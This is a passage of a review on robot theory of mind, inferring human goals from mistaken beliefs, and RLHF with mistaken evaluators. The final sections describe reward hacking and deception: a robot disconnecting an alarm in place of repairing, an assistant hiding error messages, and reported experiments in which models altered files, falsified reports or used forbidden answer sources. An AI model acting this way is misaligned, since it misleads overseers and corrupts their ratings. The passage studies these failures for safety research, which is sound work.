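The slowdown reflects a general problem with planning in dynamic epistemic logic. Each event that somebody misses can add worlds to the model, and beliefs about beliefs can nest without limit, so a planner may never run out of new situations to examine. Planning in the full logic is undecidable, as is solving a POMDP with no limit on the number of steps.

Researchers have found restricted versions of epistemic planning that are no harder than ordinary planning. But Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin (2024) point out in *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision* that these versions typically forbid actions that make anyone more uncertain. That rules out most false-belief tasks, which depend on someone losing track of what is happening.

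Their solution replaces the possible worlds with two yes-or-no values for each person and each fact. One records whether the person has a true belief about the fact. The other records whether she has a "mere belief", meaning one she holds without currently observing the fact.

| True belief | Mere belief | Sally's situation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | She can see the marble, so she knows where it is |
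| Yes | Yes | She can't see it but happens to be right |
| No | Yes | She has a false belief |
| No | No | She has no belief about it |

When Sally leaves, "mere belief" changes to yes. When Anne moves the marble, "true belief" changes to no, and if Anne puts it back, Sally is right again by luck. If Sally looks through the window, she revises her false belief, so "true belief" becomes yes and "mere belief" becomes no. Pepper's logic could not represent this revision without ranking the possible worlds.

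Further values record what each person believes about the other's two values. One marble and two people require 13 values, so there are at most 2¹³, or 8,192, situations. A planner can treat each value as an ordinary fact, which makes the problem PSPACE-complete, like ordinary planning. It is therefore decidable, though solving it can still take very long in the worst case.

In return, Engesser and colleagues accept several restrictions. Their method represents beliefs about beliefs only up to the second order and assumes that nobody forgets anything. People can start or stop observing a fact, but the system has no action for telling someone something, so a designer would have to add one before a robot could mention the salt. If Anne can see that Sally isn't watching the marble, the system also has to assume that Anne knows whether Sally's belief about it is true, which is often unrealistic.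 Engesser and colleagues show that the method can represent several versions of the Sally-Anne test, but they don't report trials with a robot.

In *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind*, Shvo, Hari and colleagues (2022) instead limit the kinds of belief their robot can store. It can store "Alice believes that the bowl is in cabinet 1" but not "Alice believes that the bowl is in cabinet 1 or cabinet 2", and it can nest beliefs only to a fixed depth. With these limits, a program can translate the whole problem into an ordinary planning problem and give it to an existing planner.

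Suppose Alice leaves a bowl in cabinet 1 and Bob moves it to cabinet 2 while she is out. When she comes back and takes a can of soup, Pepper infers from a list of possible goals that she is making soup, because a can of soup would be no use for making coffee. It then works out two plans for getting the bowl, one based on Alice's beliefs, which starts with cabinet 1, and one based on its own, which starts with cabinet 2. Pepper then looks for something it can do so that they both agree about which plans will work.

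Pepper can either tell Alice where the bowl is or put it back in cabinet 1, which makes her belief true again. But the goal of agreement also allowed an absurd solution. Pepper could tell Alice that the bowl wasn't in cabinet 1 and then hide it somewhere else, and they would then agree that neither plan worked. The researchers had to add the requirement that at least one plan still works and that Alice believes it will.

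The robot can also prevent mistakes that nobody could undo. In another scene, Bob thinks Eve has gone and is about to tell Alice a secret about Eve's birthday party, but Eve is standing just outside the door. Pepper closes the door. If it waited until Bob's false belief caused trouble, Eve would already have heard the secret.

In small scenes like these, Shvo and colleagues' system could work out Alice's plan in under 1.5 seconds and a remedy in under 2.5. In larger scenes, either step could take minutes, and computation grows quickly with the number of people and the depth of their beliefs. The robot deals with false beliefs that already exist. Unlike the pasta planner, it doesn't choose its earlier actions to avoid causing them.

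### How people respond to the help

Shvo and colleagues also showed people videos of Pepper pointing out the bowl, replacing a missing phone charger and closing the door. Viewers rated the robot as more helpful, and as better at recognising, predicting and adapting to what people think, than a robot without this reasoning, and all 12 comparisons were statistically reliable. But the researchers had scripted Pepper's arm movements, closed the door themselves and put the charger in its hand while the camera was off. Viewers therefore liked the robot's choice of help, but the videos don't show whether Pepper could have provided that help on its own.

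Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025), in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, let people take part, although only online with a simulated robot. It used an extended version of the probabilistic model that Hellou and colleagues had earlier tried with actors. The 110 participants first saw a room with a ball and a teddy bear in it. Fog then hid the room and the toys changed places, so the participants had a false belief about where each toy was. Only after that did the robot ask them whether to start with the object on the left or the one on the right. Each of them met one of four robots:

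- One took account of both beliefs and wishes. It said that someone had apparently moved the toys, asked whether to take this one or go to the other place, and did as the participant wished.
- One took account only of beliefs. It mentioned the swap but then picked up whatever it had found.
- One took account only of wishes. It went to the chosen side and said it was picking up the object the participant had suggested, although it was the wrong toy.
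- One ignored both and went to the side that the participant had not chosen.

Participants found the two robots that mentioned the swap more transparent. Transparency here combines how well participants understood the robot, how well they could predict it, and how closely its behavior matched their expectations. Whether the robot considered wishes as well as beliefs made no reliable difference to transparency or to how well participants thought the robot understood them.

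People trusted the robot that considered only beliefs more than the one that ignored both beliefs and wishes, but no other pair of robots differed reliably in trust. These results didn't support Angelopoulos and colleagues' prediction that people would trust the most transparent robot most. People did rate the robot that considered both beliefs and wishes as more competent than the two that never mentioned the swap. The four robots didn't differ reliably in how warm they seemed or how uncomfortable they made people feel.

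The study didn't measure whether the robot's help improved the result of the task. The robots also differed in what they said, and a robot that reported every surprise without any model of the participant's beliefs might have seemed just as transparent. In the face-to-face study with the coloured balls, correcting false beliefs didn't affect trust either.

A sushi-making experiment by Moritz Buehler and colleagues, described by Angelopoulos and colleagues, offers some evidence that well-chosen information helps people in practice. When a robot told people about things they had missed, they recovered from their mistakes much earlier than people who received no information. However, a hidden person was controlling the robot, so the experiment doesn't show that a robot can choose this information itself.

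### Noticing a mistake on video

The planners described above start with a list of facts, places and possible actions. A household robot would have to work these out from what it sees. *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether vision-language models, which take in images or video as well as text, can do this. The benchmark has 590 examples, each with a video from a simulated home. In some, the robot has to correct a false belief, for instance when a character comes back to look for something that somebody else has moved. In the others, it has to infer a goal nobody has stated. Some of the characters are children or use wheelchairs, so they may know where an object is but be unable to reach it.

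After watching the video, a model has to write down what happened, what the person and the robot each believe, what the robot should want and intend, its decision, and a list of actions such as "open (fridge)". Nine trained people did better than every model. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 2.91% for its actions, and 0.82% when it skipped the steps before the decision. A smaller model trained on the benchmark's own examples scored about 12 percentage points higher than GPT-4o.

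The untrained models often made mistakes before they reached any question about beliefs. They described clothes and furniture but missed who had moved where and in what order. They then inferred people's goals from the setting. For example, they inferred that a person in a kitchen wanted to clean the dishes when she was looking for something someone else had taken.

In MindPower, the video has already reached the point where help is needed, so a model doesn't have to decide when to act. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) puts the robot into the simulated home while events are still unfolding. In one example, David has a false belief about where an apple is. The robot should do nothing while the belief makes no difference to him. Once he looks for the apple and can't find it, the robot should fetch it from the fridge.

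The researchers count how often a system intervenes within the right period when somebody needs help, and how often it stays silent throughout when nobody does. They also check by hand whether its actions completed the task. Their own system, MindClaw, keeps separate records of where each object is and where each person believes it is. A component called the Trigger decides whether to update these records, reason about the person, act or do nothing. The other systems are vision-language models connected directly to the simulator.

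| System | Intervened in time when needed | Stayed silent when not needed | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindClaw | 35.71% | 99.90% | 14.36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.59% | 99.51% | 3.80% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.05% | 94.27% | 0.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.00% | 86.61% | 2.25% |
| OneThinker | 0.00% | 100.00% | 0.00% |

(The paper's abstract gives MindClaw's rate of timely intervention as 36.63%, but 35.71% is the figure that fits its reported average.)

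A robot that never intervenes is right whenever nobody needs help, so it gets 50% on the combined score, which averages the first two columns. GPT-5.4 did only slightly better, at 55%. OneThinker, a model designed for reasoning about video, stayed silent in every episode. Gemini intervened in about 13% of the episodes in which nobody needed help, and never intervened in time when somebody did.

MindClaw did better but still missed almost two thirds of the cases in which someone needed help, and even a timely intervention could fail if the robot chose the wrong actions. Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Without the table of beliefs, MindClaw completed no tasks, and the Trigger failed to call for an action in 76% of the cases that required one. The Trigger also uses rules that a program extracted from earlier successes and failures. Without these rules, MindClaw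 completed only 3.06% of the tasks. The usual error was to do nothing when it should have recorded what a person believed, so later steps had no false belief to find.

A stronger language model in the Trigger made little difference. GPT-5.5 chose the right operation 89.71% of the time, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B did so 88.76% of the time. Both scores are inflated because "do nothing" is so often correct. Without those cases, they fell to 64.14% and 60.54%.

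MindClaw's lead over the other models is partly due to its rules, which came from practice in the same kind of simulated home. The other models had no such practice, so the comparison can't show how much of the lead comes from keeping separate beliefs. The results without the belief table are a better measure of this effect, because the rest of the system stayed the same.

MindHelper also tests only whether a robot can react to a false belief. Somebody else moves the apple, so the robot never has to consider what its own actions will lead David to believe. The robot is also supposed to wait until David's mistake gets in his way. If it told him where the apple was as he stood up to fetch it, it would save him the search but would probably have spoken too soon under the benchmark's rules.

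## How can a machine learn what people want when their actions rest on mistakes?

The planners in the last section started with a description of the person's task, and most of the other assistants chose from a short list of goals. Without this information, a machine has to infer a person's desires from her actions. This is difficult when she is mistaken, because the same action can come from an unusual desire or from a false belief.

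In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward function and learns a policy that earns a high total reward. *Inverse* reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Unlike copying the behaviour, learning a reward function lets a machine plan for situations the person never faced. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the largest application they know of. Google Maps learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, including how they weigh distance against traffic, hills and scenery, and this improved the quality of its routes by 16–24%.

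To infer a reward function from behaviour, a machine must assume something about how people choose. It usually assumes that they understand how the world works and choose well apart from random errors. If a driver makes a long detour because she wrongly thinks a bridge is closed, such a machine will infer that she dislikes the bridge.

### The marble or the basket

Suppose Anne has moved the marble to the box, and Sally comes back and walks to the basket. Before seeing her walk there, an observer thought there was an 80% chance that she wanted the marble and a 20% chance that she wanted the basket itself, perhaps to carry something. Sally has a 95% chance of taking the route that fits her goal and belief, and otherwise takes the other route.

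If the observer assumes that Sally knows the marble has moved, she would walk to the basket for the marble only by accident. The two explanations then have these weights:

- She wants the marble: 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04
- She wants the basket: 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19

The probability that she wants the marble is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%.

A second observer thinks there is a 0.9 chance that Sally missed the move. If she wants the marble, the probability that she walks to the basket is now

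0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

The weight for the marble becomes 0.8 × 0.86 = 0.688 and the weight for the basket is still 0.19, so the probability that she wants the marble is 0.688 / 0.878, or about 78%. The first observer might bring her an empty basket, while the second would tell her to look in the box.

More observations of the same kind make the first observer more confident in the wrong answer. If Anne secretly moves the marble again the next day and Sally again walks to the basket, the first observer's estimate falls from 17% to about 1%, while the second observer's stays near 78%. This happens because the first observer allows for random errors, but Sally makes the same error every time Anne moves the marble.

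### A block that the teacher couldn't see

A learner faces a similar problem when a teacher demonstrates a task but cannot see everything in front of her. Breazeal and colleagues tested how 41 people and a simulated version of Leonardo handled this. A teacher sat opposite 20 of the people and put pegs into the holes of several square blocks. A barrier hid a blue block from the teacher but not from the learner, so she left its hole empty. After two demonstrations, these learners applied the rule to new blocks. The other 21 people saw only pictures of the finished arrangements and then chose the picture that best fitted the rule.

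| Learners | Fill every hole | Fill all but blue, or all but that block | Another rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people with a teacher | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| 21 people without a teacher | 1 | 12 | 8 |

Most people with a teacher inferred some other rule, based for instance on the number of blocks or their arrangement, and few agreed with each other. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that people with a teacher avoided "all but blue" than that they understood her intention. The groups also differed in that one watched a live demonstration and the other looked at pictures. In another task, the teacher marked only red and green blocks and ignored those that seemed to belong to the learner. Sixteen of the 20 people with a teacher inferred "mark red and green", compared with 7 of the 21 without one.

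The simulated Leonardo ran two copies of its learning program, one on its own beliefs and one on the beliefs it attributed to the teacher. Each copy compared the blocks before and after the demonstration and searched for a goal that explained the changes. The beliefs attributed to the teacher included no blue block, so "fill every hole" was consistent with all of them, and the robot took this to be the rule she meant to teach. When the researchers switched off the copy that used the teacher's beliefs, the robot learned "fill all but blue" instead.

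The teacher did not know about the blue block, which is not strictly the same as being mistaken about it. But the learner could still treat that lack of knowledge as part of what the teacher wanted, the same kind of error made by the observer who thought Sally wanted the basket.

### Donuts, noodles and temptation

Leonardo could work out what the teacher saw from where she was sitting. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) wanted a program to infer a person's beliefs and preferences together, while allowing for temptation.

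Each possible person in the model prefers some restaurants to others, has beliefs about which ones are open, and may value immediate rewards too highly. A reward that is *d* steps away counts for 1 / (1 + *kd*) of its value, where a larger *k* means more impatience. Someone like this might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. A "naive" person doesn't foresee that she will change her mind, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it.

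Like the food-truck model of Baker and colleagues, the program uses inverse planning, but it also infers how impatient the person is and how often she makes random errors.

In one scene, someone takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. In another, he takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop but passes a closed noodle shop. He may have been avoiding temptation, or he may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The model represents how these possibilities depend on each other. His route suggests that he likes noodles if he believed the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if he knew it was closed.

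Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain the first scene and 40 to explain the second. In both cases, people's three most likely kinds of explanation matched the model's, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation. In a separate experiment, 120 people who knew that the person had accurate information, and had already seen him go to the café twice, preferred explanations involving temptation. This fits the idea that people consider what someone knows before they infer what he wants, although the earlier visits could also have influenced their answers.

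In the last experiment, someone went to a donut shop twice and the vegetarian café once. The model gave a 59% probability that he preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. The margin of error on the human figure is seven percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split. Still, a program that didn't allow for temptation concluded that he preferred donuts, because he chose them more often.

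As in the food-truck study, the model counts as successful because it agrees with human judges about an imaginary person. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs other ways to evaluate such programs.

### Mistaken ideas about how the world works

Sally is wrong about the state of the world, but people can also be wrong about what their actions do. For example, a driver who brakes too late on an icy road may know exactly where she is but underestimate how far the car will slide. In POMDP terms, she has the wrong transition function *T*.

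Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model a person's estimate of how good an action is as

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum covers the states *s′* that might follow, *R* is the reward, and *V* is the value of continuing from there. The person chooses actions with higher values of *Q* more often. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning uses the real *T* and looks for the *R* that best explains the person's actions. Reddy and colleagues start with tasks whose *R* they already know, and look for the *T* that the person seems to believe. They can then use this *T* to infer what the person wants in new tasks.

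In a simulated grid, this method recovered the rewards of a user with badly wrong beliefs, while the ordinary method failed. A third method tried to learn *R* and *T* at the same time. It did better than chance but much worse than learning *T* first.

Reddy and colleagues also studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity, and the program found that their actions would have made more sense if the game had run more slowly. It used this imagined slower game to infer where each player was trying to go, then chose the thruster that would take the spacecraft there in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. They also agreed more strongly that the game did what they intended (5.25 on a seven-point scale, compared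 with 2.75 without help).

These results show that the learned model was useful, but not that the players held the beliefs it describes. Someone who understands the game but reacts slowly would also play as if it ran at a lower speed. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people might know how something works but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too complicated.

*What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) presents a method that does not need tasks with a known reward. It learns a person's preferences and her beliefs about a robot together, from her ratings of what the robot does. In one simulation, the person thinks the "up" command moves the robot down and the "down" command moves it up. Methods that assumed she understood the commands learned the opposite of her preferences, while the new method recovered the right pattern.

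They then asked people to rate a robot that fetches coffee in the rain. It can use an umbrella, but may then spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other saw a mobile robot. The humanoid group thought a spill was more likely, although the researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill. That group also cared more about the robot getting wet. The program inferred both differences correctly, but a version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred that people cared more about the mobile robot getting wet. Each group had only 12 valid responses, so this is more an illustration than a firm result.

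These methods matter only if mistaken ideas about the world change what people tell a machine. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial in which 211 people helped plan routes for a character called Elfie. Elfie had to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. Some people read that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the edges. Everyone had the same goal, and nobody saw Elfie follow a route, so they couldn't find out what the ground was like.

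The instructions changed how dangerous people thought the edges were, which changed their feedback, whether they chose between two routes, corrected a route or put obstacles in Elfie's way. If the ground is stable, a machine that ignores people's beliefs could conclude that they prefer long routes. The instructions described the ground without telling people which route to choose, but the version about slippery ground began with "BE CAREFUL!", so some people may have treated it as advice. The trial measured people's feedback, not the reward function that a machine would learn from it.

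### What people want and what they expect

People often judge an event by what they expect it to lead to. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of someone choosing between two short clips of a robot looking for treasure. In one, the robot takes one step to the left edge of a grid. In the other, it takes two steps towards the treasure. She picks the first because she wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, close to the treasure.

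One common method assumes that people add up only the rewards within each clip, so it ignores what she expects to happen next. Another assumes that she judges each step by how good it really was. A machine that uses the second method and knows that the left edge is a dead end will conclude that there must be something she likes there. Marklund and Van Roy instead assume that she gives each clip the score

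Σ r(s, a) + V(s_T)

The sum is the reward within the clip, and *V* is what she expects to gain after its last state, *s_T*. A false belief about the edges of the grid affects *V* but not *r*.

Comparing clips that end in the same place can separate the two. *V* is then the same for both clips, so any preference between them must come from *r*. If she liked the left edge for its own sake, she would prefer a clip in which the robot stopped there on the way. If she only expected the edge to lead to the treasure, the stop would waste time.

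Marklund and Van Roy prove that any *r* and *V* that fit all of a person's choices between clips include a correct account of what she wants, even if her expectations are wrong. The proof requires that a reward function can express her goals and that she judges each clip by imagining a future in which its effects eventually wear off. Real people may not meet these conditions, and a limited number of observed choices would not reveal all their preferences.

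Failing to separate wants from expectations can do harm even when the expectations are correct. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, an assistant should cook them more often, but if she eats them only for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

They also describe a task in which an agent can reach a rewarding goal only through an unpleasant intermediate stage, and then has to wait a long time before trying again. Suppose the goal is worth 20 points, the intermediate stage loses one point, and a full cycle takes 100 steps. An agent that keeps repeating the cycle averages 0.19 points per step. Suppose a machine then notices that people like to see the agent at the intermediate stage, and wrongly gives that stage a reward of one point. Staying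 there forever now seems to earn one point per step, compared with 0.21 for repeating the cycle. The agent therefore stays there and actually loses one point per step.

### Many explanations for one walk

Sally's walk to the basket has more possible explanations than the two in the calculation:

| What she wants | Where she thinks the marble is | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| The marble | The basket | Does what gets her what she wants |
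| The basket | Anywhere | Does what gets her what she wants |
| To avoid the marble | The box | Does what gets her what she wants |
| To avoid the marble | The basket | Does the opposite of what would get her what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | Anywhere | Always walks to the basket |

The last two explanations are absurd, but they fit her behaviour as well as the others do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this is a general problem. They treat a person as a reward function *R* together with a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy *π*:

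p(R) = π

The planner covers everything that affects how she pursues her goals, including biases and false beliefs. For any policy *π* and any reward function *R*, some planner *p* produces *π* when given *R*, because *p* can ignore *R* and always produce *π*, like the Sally who always walks to the basket. So even perfect knowledge of what someone does in every situation isn't enough to determine what she wants, which is called the problem of identifiability.

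Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't help a machine learn what she wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both planner and reward function. A planner that ignores rewards is among the simplest explanations of any behaviour. A realistic account of a person is much longer, since it has to specify when she is biased and by how much. For a realistic account in which she tries to get what she wants, there is another, almost as short, in which she wants the opposite and always tries to fail. A machine that accepted the second account would work against her.

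People nevertheless often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they couldn't have learned from behaviour alone. A machine would need such assumptions too.

Gong and Zhang reply that the result depends on assuming nothing about the planner. If the machine assumes that people act sensibly on their beliefs, it only has to infer their beliefs and desires. This assumption rules out the explanations in the last two rows of the table. The first three remain, and they accept that their method can't always tell such explanations apart.

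### What can narrow the choice

Assuming that people are roughly rational is therefore a start, but the machine also has to know how they are irrational. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and finishes late because she underestimated the work. A machine that attributes the delay to a love of short-term pleasure might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete the paper so that she can write it again.

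Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and either that she plans fairly well or that the machine knows what she wants in some of the tasks. Learning the biases of simulated people worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network that learned them planned inexactly, and its planning errors usually outweighed the benefit. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without first working out how the person plans. This still requires examples in which somebody knows the reward.

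A wrong assumption sometimes causes only a small error. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulated people who underestimated how often they would slip in an unintended direction. The machine estimated their rewards almost correctly when this belief hardly changed their behaviour, and its error grew as their behaviour changed more. A machine can safely ignore many false beliefs, just as the pasta planner ignored the cook's mistake about the counter.

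A machine can use evidence of what a person has seen to identify her false beliefs before she acts on them. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026), a robot estimates where a person thinks objects are and compares this with where they actually are. A language model then selects the mistakes that matter to her current activity, so that the robot can tell her about them. The robot already knows the activity, but the same evidence would help it infer what she wants.

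Evidence about what Sally saw can keep the observer from drawing the wrong conclusion about her goal, but it may not reveal what that goal is. If the observer is certain that she missed the move, the probability that she wants the marble stays at 80%, as it was before she walked to the basket. She would have gone there whether she wanted the marble or the basket, so the observer learns nothing about her goal from the walk.

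To learn what Sally wants, the observer must see her in a situation where the two goals lead to different actions. Suppose the next day Sally watches Anne put the marble in the box, and then walks to the box. For the second observer, the probability that she wants the marble rises from 78% to about 99%. Reddy and colleagues also found that more training tasks gave a more accurate picture of a simulated user's beliefs. With only one task, a program can account for any action by assuming that the user expected it to lead straight to the goal.

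This works only if something stays the same from one task to the next. Sally might want the marble one day and the basket another. Shah and colleagues note that people may also have different biases in different kinds of task, so what a machine learns from watching someone play chess may not apply when that person cooks.

A machine can also ask people what they want, and *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a person's demonstrations to choose the questions. For each feature of the task, the program measures how much the demonstrations vary, then compares this with the variation expected if the person were trying to control that feature and if they were not. This can direct the questions to what the demonstrations leave unclear.

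Asking people what they want interrupts them, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even the order of questions can change what people say about their own values. The wording also matters when someone is mistaken. If the robot asks Sally what she is looking for, she can say she wants the marble. If it asks whether to bring her the basket, she may say yes because she thinks the marble is inside.

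## What should an agent be rewarded for when the person judging it can be mistaken?

If a robot offers to bring Sally the basket and learns from her saying yes, it learns the wrong thing. Companies also train language models on people's answers, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two examples of a model's behaviour and say which they prefer. A program fits a reward function that predicts their choices, and further training pushes the model to score as highly as possible on it. The models behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude all went through some version of this.

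A person who gives feedback can be wrong about what the agent did, just as Sally is wrong about what is in the basket, but here the agent's own behaviour may have caused the mistake. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts an early case from 2017, in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be holding it, so the evaluators approved and the training rewarded the wrong behaviour.

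### A quiet machine

Suppose a factory machine breaks down and its alarm goes off. From her office, the supervisor can hear the alarm but can't see the machine. She also receives the bills for spare parts. A working machine is worth 10 points to her, and the parts for a repair cost 2. A maintenance robot can either repair the machine or disconnect the alarm.

| What the robot does | What it is worth | What the supervisor notices | Her rating |
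|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the machine | 8 | Silence and a bill for parts | 8 |
| Disconnects the alarm | 0 | Silence and no bill | 10 |

She assumes that a quiet machine is a repaired one, so when the alarm stops and no bill arrives, she thinks the repair was free. If the robot's training uses her ratings as the reward, it will learn to disconnect alarms. It only has to try both actions and repeat the one she rates more highly, which requires neither a theory of mind nor any intention to deceive her.

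### Inflating and overjustifying

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF rewards in general when the evaluator sees only part of what happens. Let *s* be everything that happens, *o* the part she observes, and *G(s)* what *s* is really worth. After observing *o*, she gives a probability *B(s′ | o)* to each possible course of events *s′*. Her rating is the expected worth under that belief:

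G<sub>obs</sub>(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

Lang and colleagues assume that the person judging usually prefers whichever behaviour she rates more highly, with some random error. If the same events always produce the same observations, and the program has unlimited comparisons to learn from, it learns her rating, *G*<sub>obs</sub>, as its reward function, up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. The best policy under this reward function has the highest average rating, *J*<sub>obs</sub>, but may not have the highest average worth, *J*.

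A rating can be too high or too low, so there are two kinds of error:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G<sub>obs</sub>(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G<sub>obs</sub>(s))

The overestimation error, *E⁺*, is 10 when the robot disconnects the alarm and zero when it repairs the machine. Lang and colleagues then define two faults by comparing a policy with the one that is really best:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it raises the average overestimation error and gets a higher average rating.
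- It shows *overjustification* if it lowers the average underestimation error, *E⁻*, but is worth less.

The robot that disconnects alarms shows deceptive inflation. Overjustification arises when the supervisor is more suspicious. Suppose she thinks that silence with a bill for parts means a real repair, worth 8 points, only half of the time, and wasted parts, worth −2, the other half. She will rate an honest repair at 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−2) = 3. She is no longer fooled by silence without a bill, so she rates it at 0. The robot can also stop production after a repair to show her the machine, which reduces the value by 3 points. She rates this at its true value of 5, so the robot learns to give her a tour after every repair. She is now right about the machine, but she gets 5 points when she would have had 8 if she had trusted an honest repair. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student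 who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that these two faults cover every case of the problem. If the same events always produce the same observations, and the policies that are best by the ratings differ from those that are really best, then a policy that is best only by the ratings must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is simple arithmetic. The two errors make up the whole difference between rating and worth, so

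J<sub>obs</sub> = J + average E⁺ − average E⁻

The policy with the highest ratings has a higher *J*<sub>obs</sub> than the best policy but a lower *J*. This is possible only if its average *E⁺* is higher than the best policy's or its average *E⁻* is lower.

The theorem applies to perfectly trained agents and doesn't quantify how much value they lose. It also assumes evaluators who weigh probabilities more consistently than real people do, though Lang and colleagues expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad. The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves and how its surroundings work. A supervisor who knew that this robot always disconnects alarms would rate its silences at 0, but would also have little need to evaluate it.

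### Would a more suspicious evaluator help?

To find out how much suspicion is enough, Lang and colleagues consider an assistant that installs software. It has installed one package and can now try a second, which is worth 10 if it works and −5 if it fails. The assistant can also suppress error messages. The user reads only the log, and dislikes a hidden failure by a further *r* points. When the log doesn't mention the second package, she gives a probability *p* to a hidden failure and otherwise assumes that the assistant didn't try. She therefore rates this silence at −*p*(5 + *r*), and a failure that she can read about at −5. Hiding failures gets better ratings whenever

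p < 5 / (5 + r)

If *r* is 5, the agent benefits from hiding a failure unless she suspects a hidden failure at least half of the time when the log shows nothing.

Too much suspicion also causes problems. If the second package will probably fail, the assistant should not try to install it. But a very suspicious user takes silence as a sign of a hidden failure, so the assistant learns to attempt the installation openly anyway. In another version, a successful installation leaves no message. A trusting user then assumes that silence means success, so the assistant learns to skip the work. A sceptical user assumes that the assistant skipped the work, so it learns to print long logs that she doesn't want to read. In simulations, agents switched from one behaviour to another almost exactly where the theory predicted.

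### What happens to real models

Experiments with language models have since produced similar behaviour, although mostly in tests that gave the models an opportunity to cheat. Lang and Forré describe a 2024 experiment in which a model altered a file without the evaluator's knowledge, so that a checklist seemed complete. In another, models misled people who had too little time or expertise to check the models' answers. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when small models were rewarded only for success at a search task, their use of a forbidden source of answers rose from under 1% to almost 100%.

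A model may also come to act on what it believes about the evaluator. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an early and a late version of a model from the same training run. Some copies of each version believed that the grader rewards finishing the task, and others believed that it rewards honesty. Which belief a copy held had a small effect on how often the early version broke a promise or falsified a report, but a large effect for the late version.

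Training on feedback doesn't always make models more deceptive. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how far models moved a listener's beliefs from the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1. When a large Llama model had to persuade a buyer to view a house, its score rose from 0.20 before Meta's instruction tuning to 0.67 after it. When the model had to persuade a patient to live more healthily, the score fell from 0.52 to 0.33. This is probably because a misleading description helps to sell a house, while accurate information is often enough to make the case for healthy habits.

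Even evaluators who see everything can also give misleading feedback if they misjudge what an agent is able to do. Someone might prefer a short route along a cliff because she expects the trained agent to walk it perfectly, but an agent that still stumbles could fall. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred.

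### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

If the robot's designers know that the supervisor takes silence for a repair, they can use this to interpret her ratings. Lang and Forré give a general method, which starts from *features*, the things about a situation that a person cares about. Let *λᵢ* be how much of feature *i* is really present, *εᵢ* how much of it the person believes is present, and *vᵢ* how much she values it. Then

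worth = Σ λᵢ · vᵢ

rating = Σ εᵢ · vᵢ

Her values are the same in both equations, so a program can look for the values that explain her ratings, given what she believed, and then apply them to what really happened.

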